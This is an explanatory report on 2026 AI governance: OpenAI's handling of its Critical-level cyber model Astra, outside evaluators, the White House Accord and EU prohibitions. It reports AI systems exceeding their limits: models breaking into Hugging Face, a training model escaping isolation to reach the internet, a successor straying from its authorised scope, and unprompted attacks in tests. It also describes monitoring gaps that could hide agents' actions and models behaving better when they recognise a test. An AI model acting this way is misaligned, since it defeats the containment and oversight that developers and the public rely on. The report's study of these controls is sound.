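| Cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Without human help, builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many "hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal" |
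| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

The framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. When OpenAI was preparing for its first High models, it described that level as including working zero-day attacks on "well-defended systems", a higher bar than the framework's "reasonably hardened targets". A model could therefore qualify as High under the framework but not under the other description.

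At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect the model against theft during development. It also needs safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before using it widely within the company. At the Critical level, it must also have enough safeguards during development to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whether or not it plans a release. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

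The decision goes through several people:

1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests and write a report on what the model can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached a threshold, and can ask for deeper study by experts or outside testers.
2. If the model has reached one, the staff write a second report on the safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
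3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also chooses the group's members and can decide without the group.
4. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first find that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

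ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company when this version came out in 2025. But the blog objected that the framework left open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it wasn't "much of a commitment".

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI was already tightening its controls when it tested Astra. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. In response, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time. The two-week halt in reinforcement learning that summer also covered some of Astra's training.

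On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused Astra work that did not meet the new security controls and set up automated monitoring of everything Astra did with tools, including during training and testing. On 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still paused, and safety research was to resume first. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

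On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a public test of building exploits from known flaws. Its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded on these much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test. In separate work with experts, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built complete attacks from them.

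The definition requires "many" critical systems, but the published evidence covers only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence, and under the framework it should consider all of it rather than a single score. If OpenAI was unsure, it chose the more cautious answer.

OpenAI then had to show that the safeguards were good enough. In its tests of attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if ten different attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs to detect misuse, and makes Astra refuse more when an account looks risky.

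OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack targets without being told to, by giving it very hard tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra attacked them in none. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in real use.

The rollout began on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI released its model and restricted some uses, whereas Anthropic had withheld a whole model. OpenAI's approach lets more people benefit, but the public then depends on refusals and monitoring to block access to the dangerous abilities.

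### Did the framework allow the release?

OpenAI maintains that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The framework's general condition for release is that the risk be sufficiently reduced, and it does not forbid releasing a Critical model that meets this condition.

The instruction to halt development is harder to reconcile with what happened. The 2025 framework describes security and safeguards for the High level only, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 the update was still unfinished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI released Astra before publishing a new version. The Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document from May, did not provide the missing update. It explains how the company meets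 legal requirements in California and the EU, and OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

OpenAI could argue that the missing Critical standards need not be in the framework itself, and that the security requirements it set in August were those standards. It restarted its largest run only once these requirements were in place. It could also argue that the duty to halt begins only when a model reaches the Critical level, and that before 1 September it had only been unable to rule this out. But by that reasoning, a company could keep developing a model for as long as it remained unsure. Anthropic's rule in 2025 was more cautious, since the same uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 was enough to require stronger safeguards.

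The first defence is better, but it has a weakness. OpenAI continued some Astra work throughout August, while it was still writing the requirements that Astra had to meet. A company that sets a standard when its model is finished or nearly finished can fit the standard to the safeguards it already has. The published requirements also contain few numerical thresholds that a model could fail to meet, such as a minimum refusal rate. This supports ailabwatch's complaint. The release probably satisfied the general condition as OpenAI interpreted it, but OpenAI had not first published the Critical standard that its framework called for.

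### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, a pause that lasted 11 days according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Training resumed on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company did not disclose the resumption until 23 October.

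During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training systems. After the July incident, it had kept a few restricted connections for services such as logging and checking users' identities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access.

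In 11 days, OpenAI found weaknesses that its August review had missed, which is the clearest evidence from 2026 that a pause can be useful. It also gives reason to doubt the company's earlier confidence in its controls. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

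According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make the decision without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

OpenAI also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far, partly because it was so good at staying within its scope.

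### Safety cases before training

Capability thresholds are of limited help with incidents like these. The models did damage, or could have, before release, and the July incident did not involve a model that OpenAI had rated Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. They would have to justify the work before continuing it, whereas a threshold lets them continue until a test reveals a danger.

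The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documentation should cover:

- *Alignment.* Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit their tests. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which training stops. The programs that grade a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to make its reasoning look good.
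- *Containment.* Developers should repeatedly attack their own training environments, using partly trained versions of the model, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring.* Live monitors should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm.

OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since the abilities that appear as models grow are harder to predict than the behaviour of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so a safety argument that was sound at the start of a run may not hold a month later, and the developer would have to repeat the tests and update the argument during training. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment.

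By November, OpenAI had adopted some of these ideas. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how the model will behave. Later, when the model has more access, its alignment matters more. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its frontier models with tools.

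These requirements are stricter than the framework's, but they do not amount to the new version OpenAI promised in August, which does not appear to have come out by then. It is also unclear whether decisions have become more independent. OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership still appoints under the 2025 framework.

### Objections to selective access

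One complaint about giving defenders a model first is that it favours large firms. Most of Glasswing's launch partners are among the world's biggest technology companies, and they could improve their products with a tool that smaller competitors were not allowed to buy. The reply is that many people without access to the model use the partners' software. When Apple or Microsoft repairs an operating system, its customers are safer too, and the Linux Foundation supports free software that small companies depend on.

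That reply works for shared software, but it does not help a hospital or small company that wants to check programs it wrote itself. Anthropic's June expansion helps by roughly quadrupling the number of organisations with access, though access could also leak from any of the new ones. OpenAI's approach reaches many more people, but its safeguards may cause more difficulty for small users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review an action that Astra's safeguards flag. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

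Another objection is that rivals soon catch up. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. If that lag held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Anthropic never expected to keep the ability to itself, so the objection does not defeat its plan. But the plan should be judged by how fast defenders install fixes, because partners who find flaws faster than they can fix them gain little from a few more months of exclusive access.

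The objection that selective access does not limit internal use is harder to answer. In both OpenAI incidents, the company was testing or training the model internally, so restricting customers' access could not have helped. Business Standard notes that Anthropic has also disclosed unsanctioned actions by its own models against outside systems. Withholding a model from the public may even increase this danger if the company uses it more heavily internally in the meantime.

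OpenAI has responded by adding internal controls since July. According to IT之家, these include a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone must first give that instruction. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something suspicious. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work, so a model could keep running for about an hour after the detection.

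## Review boards and outside evaluators

OpenAI's own leadership decided when to pause Astra and when to release it. In some other fields, a separate body makes such decisions. For example, a hospital researcher needs an ethics board's approval to try a new drug on patients. Universities, conferences and AI companies have set up bodies to review AI work too. How much harm these bodies can prevent depends largely on how early they see the work and whether they can say no.

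### Why ethics boards seldom stop AI research

In the United States, institutional review boards approve research on people. Under federal rules, they must weigh the risks to participants against the expected benefits, but should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy.

Suppose researchers want to test whether a chatbot helps novices grow a virus. A review board will check that the volunteers have agreed to take part and that the laboratory is safe, but it is not supposed to consider whether the chatbot could later help someone start an epidemic. Most AI development never reaches a board, because training a model on existing text usually doesn't count as research on human subjects. The federal rules also generally don't cover research that companies fund themselves.

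One argument for keeping the boards' job narrow is that a board that could reject a study for its eventual effect on society might block findings its members disliked. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by a committee that advises the US health department, accepts that concerns about overreach are legitimate, but recommends that boards try to reduce research-related risks to living individuals who are likely to be exposed to them, even if they are not participants. That would help a pedestrian near a test of a self-driving car, but it is much less clear that it would help the millions of people a released model might endanger.

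### Stanford's condition for funding

The computer scientist Michael Bernstein became interested in this gap after a colleague, Debra Satz, commented on a rejected grant proposal of his. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, he recalls her remark that ethics boards looked at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. In 2020, he and several colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review for researchers seeking grants from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It works as follows:

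1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. They describe the most serious risks to their own society, to groups within it and to other societies. They also give principles for reducing those risks and explain how the research design applies them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on their merits and sends only those it wants to fund to the review.
3. A panel drawn from several disciplines reads the statements and gives feedback. If it has concerns, the researchers answer them and may change their plans, sometimes over more than one round.
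4. HAI pays out the grant once the researchers have completed the process.

Many funders ask about a project's effects on society, but mostly about the benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) notes that applicants have little incentive to mention harms when the criteria refer to public benefit and societal needs. Stanford requires applicants for its research funding to name risks in order to receive it.

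*ESR* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) reports that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups, misuse of the results and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. The Stanford Daily reports 67% for one group of respondents. These figures reflect the researchers' own impressions, and the influence could be anything from an extra interview to a different research question. The responses do show that many researchers will accept such a review if it comes while they can still change their plans.

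In its first five years, the review covered more than 160 proposals, involving more than 250 researchers and over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI. The average proposal had about $420,000, far less than it costs to train a frontier model. Stanford University (2023) reported that other parts of the university were considering the review and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. CASBS, a Stanford research centre that helps run the review, has received foundation money to expand it.

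Like the government's review of pathogen research, the Stanford review gets its power from control of funding. The rule requires researchers to complete the process but does not set a level of risk above which the panel must refuse. The review also has no power over researchers who find the money elsewhere.

### Ethics review at AI conferences

Reviewers can also object to research when it is submitted for publication. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Authors had little guidance, and their statements varied widely in quality. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that also covered topics such as reproducibility, and published ethics guidelines. Reviewers could refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advised the final decision-makers. Of about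 9,000 submissions that year, the conference accepted several on the condition that authors address ethical concerns and rejected one on ethical grounds.

The checklist that NeurIPS still uses in 2026 includes questions about whether authors have discussed negative effects on society and described safeguards for releasing models that people could easily misuse. Answering them makes authors think about these risks, but it doesn't stop them from publishing a dangerous result with a frank paragraph about the danger.

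One objection to review at publication is that it comes too late, because the researchers have already built what they describe. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether objections at this stage still change the research. It uses ICLR, another leading conference, because ICLR publishes rejected submissions and their reviews. Reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, for a total of 2,498.

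A flag does not block a paper, and about a quarter of the flagged papers were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues looked for later versions of the rejected or withdrawn papers and found 446. They then compared each new version with the part of the original that had worried the reviewer.

| What the authors had changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
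| Mainly how they described or discussed the work | 153 | 34% |
| The research methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Reviewers at the next conference usually did not know about the earlier flag. In the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues examined closely, typically only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern.

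The study may understate the effect of ethics review, since it could not count authors who abandoned a project after it was flagged or avoided a risky topic because they expected a flag. It may also overstate the effect, because some of the 76 changes might have happened anyway. The objection about timing is still largely right for the research itself, but it is weaker for decisions about release, which authors can still change at this stage. Some of the 76 changes removed personal identifiers, added safety tests or restricted access to data.

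Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences review the ethics of projects before the experiments are done, and that they require authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence. Reviewing projects earlier would move conferences closer to Stanford's scheme. Neither proposal would affect a company that doesn't need a conference to release its model.

### Boards that can and cannot block a release

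AI companies can stop a model before anyone outside has seen it. Several have created boards to advise on or take part in these decisions, and the boards' powers vary widely.

| Body | Members | Can it block a release? | Known use of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council (2019) | Eight outsiders chosen by Google | No, it could only advise | None, since it never met |
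| Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft | Representatives of both companies | Yes, for models above a certain capability | Reviewed GPT-4, but Microsoft ran some tests without its approval |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (since 2024) | Directors from OpenAI's board | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (since 2023) | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Only indirectly, or in special cases | It has appointed directors, but there is no publicly known case of it stopping a release |

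Google's council lasted nine days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google then dissolved the whole council. The council had no power to block anything, and its end shows another weakness of boards like it, which is that the company can dissolve them whenever it wants.

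The joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft had formal authority to refuse approval, but it could not make a company seek it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in 2024. Microsoft at first denied it and then confirmed it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power of the four. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even for a model that met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that he could not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The confidentiality also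 prevents outsiders from knowing whether the threat of a veto has changed any decision.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mostly through the company's board, whose members it helps choose. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust's veto under the Responsible Scaling Policy covers only Risk Reports whose reasoning relies heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway.

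### Evaluators inside the company

Outside organisations used to test models shortly before release, after training had finished. METR's early work of this kind was informal, as *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this because it hopes to do the work, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

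On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches:

| Evaluator | Company | What it can examine | What it can publish |
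|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings without approval, after narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
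| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, during a six-week pilot | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

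Anthropic began giving METR this employee-level access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received office space and company computers. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Shortly before, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

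OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four evaluators can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for messaging.

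Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team ignored a warning from a monitor. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find a record of it, Apollo must leave it out, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction covers problems that nobody wrote down, which are the ones employees are most useful for pointing out.

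OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly. Korbak is hardly neutral, but the published terms support his main point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches a similar conclusion but welcomes the choice of evaluators and their planned work.

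### How independent the evaluators are

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot send them away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those staff.

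Money is less of a problem for METR than for some other evaluators. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a fee from Anthropic. Anthropic is paying its other embedded partner, the consultancy Accenture, directly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. The article also reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar question, because helping a company debug its models is closer to contract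 work than to an audit.

METR's work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives the best evidence so far about the right to publish. The project began before the embedding and was separate from it, but Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

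METR was still free to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If Anthropic had been able to suppress unwelcome findings, it would probably have suppressed this one. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because they can't see the most important evidence.

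Amodei does not include stopping a training run or a release in the evaluators' role. Their influence therefore depends on whether the company, the public or a government acts on what they report. Reporting might be enough when a company has overlooked a problem, but it is less likely to be enough when the company knows about the problem and has decided to go ahead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of oversight:

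- controls on its models during training and use, including controls to keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find

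The accord extends outside assessment to companies that had not joined Anthropic and OpenAI in their September promises. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The auditor's task is also limited. If a company sets up a monitor to catch half of all dangerous actions and it does, an auditor could confirm that the monitor works as intended without deciding whether half is enough.

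The board committee comes closest to having the power to stop work, since it must ensure that problems are fixed. The text does not cover cases where the company can't fix a problem without halting its work. OpenAI already had such a committee when its models broke into Hugging Face, so having one does not by itself prevent incidents.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its work with the four evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord. The accord does not mention employee-like access, so OpenAI could satisfy it without keeping Altman's promise. At the start of December 2026, the OpenAI pilots had been public for less than three weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run into 2027.

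The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards and acknowledged that it may later make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October, is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by early February 2027.

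## Prohibited uses: EU law, weapons and surveillance

A ban on particular uses depends on what a system is for, so a weak system can be illegal while a far more capable one is allowed. Review boards and embedded evaluators, by contrast, look at a whole project or model.

EU law allows some uses of face recognition software and forbids others. The software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to others. At an airport gate, it can lawfully compare a traveller's face with their passport photo. But the police may not connect the same software to street cameras and compare every passer-by with a watch list unless an exception applies. The airport check concerns one person, who knows about it, while the street system checks everybody. If the street system wrongly matches one passer-by in 10,000, it will flag ten innocent people to the police each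 day on a street with 100,000 daily passers-by.

### The EU's ten prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out the forbidden practices. The online guide *Chapter II* lists ten. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the last two since 2 December 2026.

| Prohibited practice | Related use that stays lawful |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions that cause significant harm | Ordinary advertising |
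| Exploiting age, disability or poverty to change behaviour harmfully | Products adapted to children or disabled people |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Credit checks based on relevant financial data |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Helping investigators assess facts linked to a crime |
| Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV | Comparing a face with a passport photo |
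| Detecting emotions at work or in education | The same for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling lawfully collected biometric data |
| Real-time identification by police in public places | Three exceptions, described below |
| Generating intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | Images made with consent |
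| Generating child sexual abuse material | General image generators with adequate protections |

The police may identify people in real time to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the third exception covers only crimes listed in an annex to the Act, which must carry sentences of at least four years. The country must first pass a law permitting such searches, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and delete the results if they don't get it. The conditions for searching recorded footage after a crime are looser.

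Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025). For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million.

### Undressing apps and the first day of enforcement

The two newest bans followed an outcry over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban on intimate images, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it". Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority, however, says in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* that the rules concern a system's intended purpose and how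 people use it, and that the technology stays legal.

Berdaï's description fits the rules better. An app built to undress people in photographs is illegal, but a general image generator remains lawful if its provider has built in adequate protections against this use. Safeguards here help decide whether a system falls under the ban, whereas *Chapter II* presents Article 5 as a list of practices that no safeguard can make lawful.

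On 2 December, the European Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites research by a German think tank that found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable that day. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

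One day is too short to judge the ban, but the missing regulators are a bigger concern because the first eight prohibitions had already applied for 22 months. Victims can also complain or go to court themselves, but Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that they must first show they are identifiable in the image. The researcher Silvia Semenzin would require whoever made or shared the image to prove consent.

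### Exceptions too wide, definitions too vague

Civil liberties groups such as EDRi and Access Now argued that the Act forbids too little. It bans employers from using software to detect whether a worker is angry, but does not stop border police from using it on a migrant. The ban on real-time identification also does not stop police from filming a demonstration and searching the recording later. Supporters of the exceptions can argue that a camera might find a kidnapped child within minutes. That is a strong argument for allowing targeted searches, but it does little to justify exempting police and border agencies from the ban on emotion detection.

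Companies complained more about vague wording. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the first prohibition, which covers techniques that distort behaviour "by appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, if significant harm is likely. If a shop's software learns when each customer is most tired and shows a countdown timer at that moment, its legality depends on how much impairment is appreciable and how large a needless purchase must be to count as significant harm. The Commission published guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. They are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says each case needs its own assessment. Because the fines are so large, this uncertainty will probably deter cautious companies more than it deters the owner of an undressing site.

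The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Some of the best-known limits on such uses have come from the companies that sell the technology.

### Google's pledges and their removal

In 2017, the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology and described its part as non-offensive. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in the spring of 2018 asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. They argued that software that finds people in drone footage can help someone decide whom to attack, even if it doesn't fire a weapon. Google announced it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

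In June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles with four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
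- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google could still work for armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge's wording also let Google decide whether software that labels objects in drone footage counted as directly helping to injure people or as a general tool for analysing images. The pledge bound only Google, and other contractors continued to work on Maven.

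Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security. They also argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rules out any particular application.

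Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. The Alphabet Workers Union complained that Google had not consulted its employees or the public. Many people who dislike arms work would accept Google's appeal to competition as a reason for a democracy to want good weapons. It is a much weaker reason to drop a pledge against surveillance that violates international norms, because respecting those norms is part of what was supposed to distinguish democracies from their rivals. Google can reply that its promise about human rights still covers the worst cases.

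### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic's dispute with the same department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over limits in an existing contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

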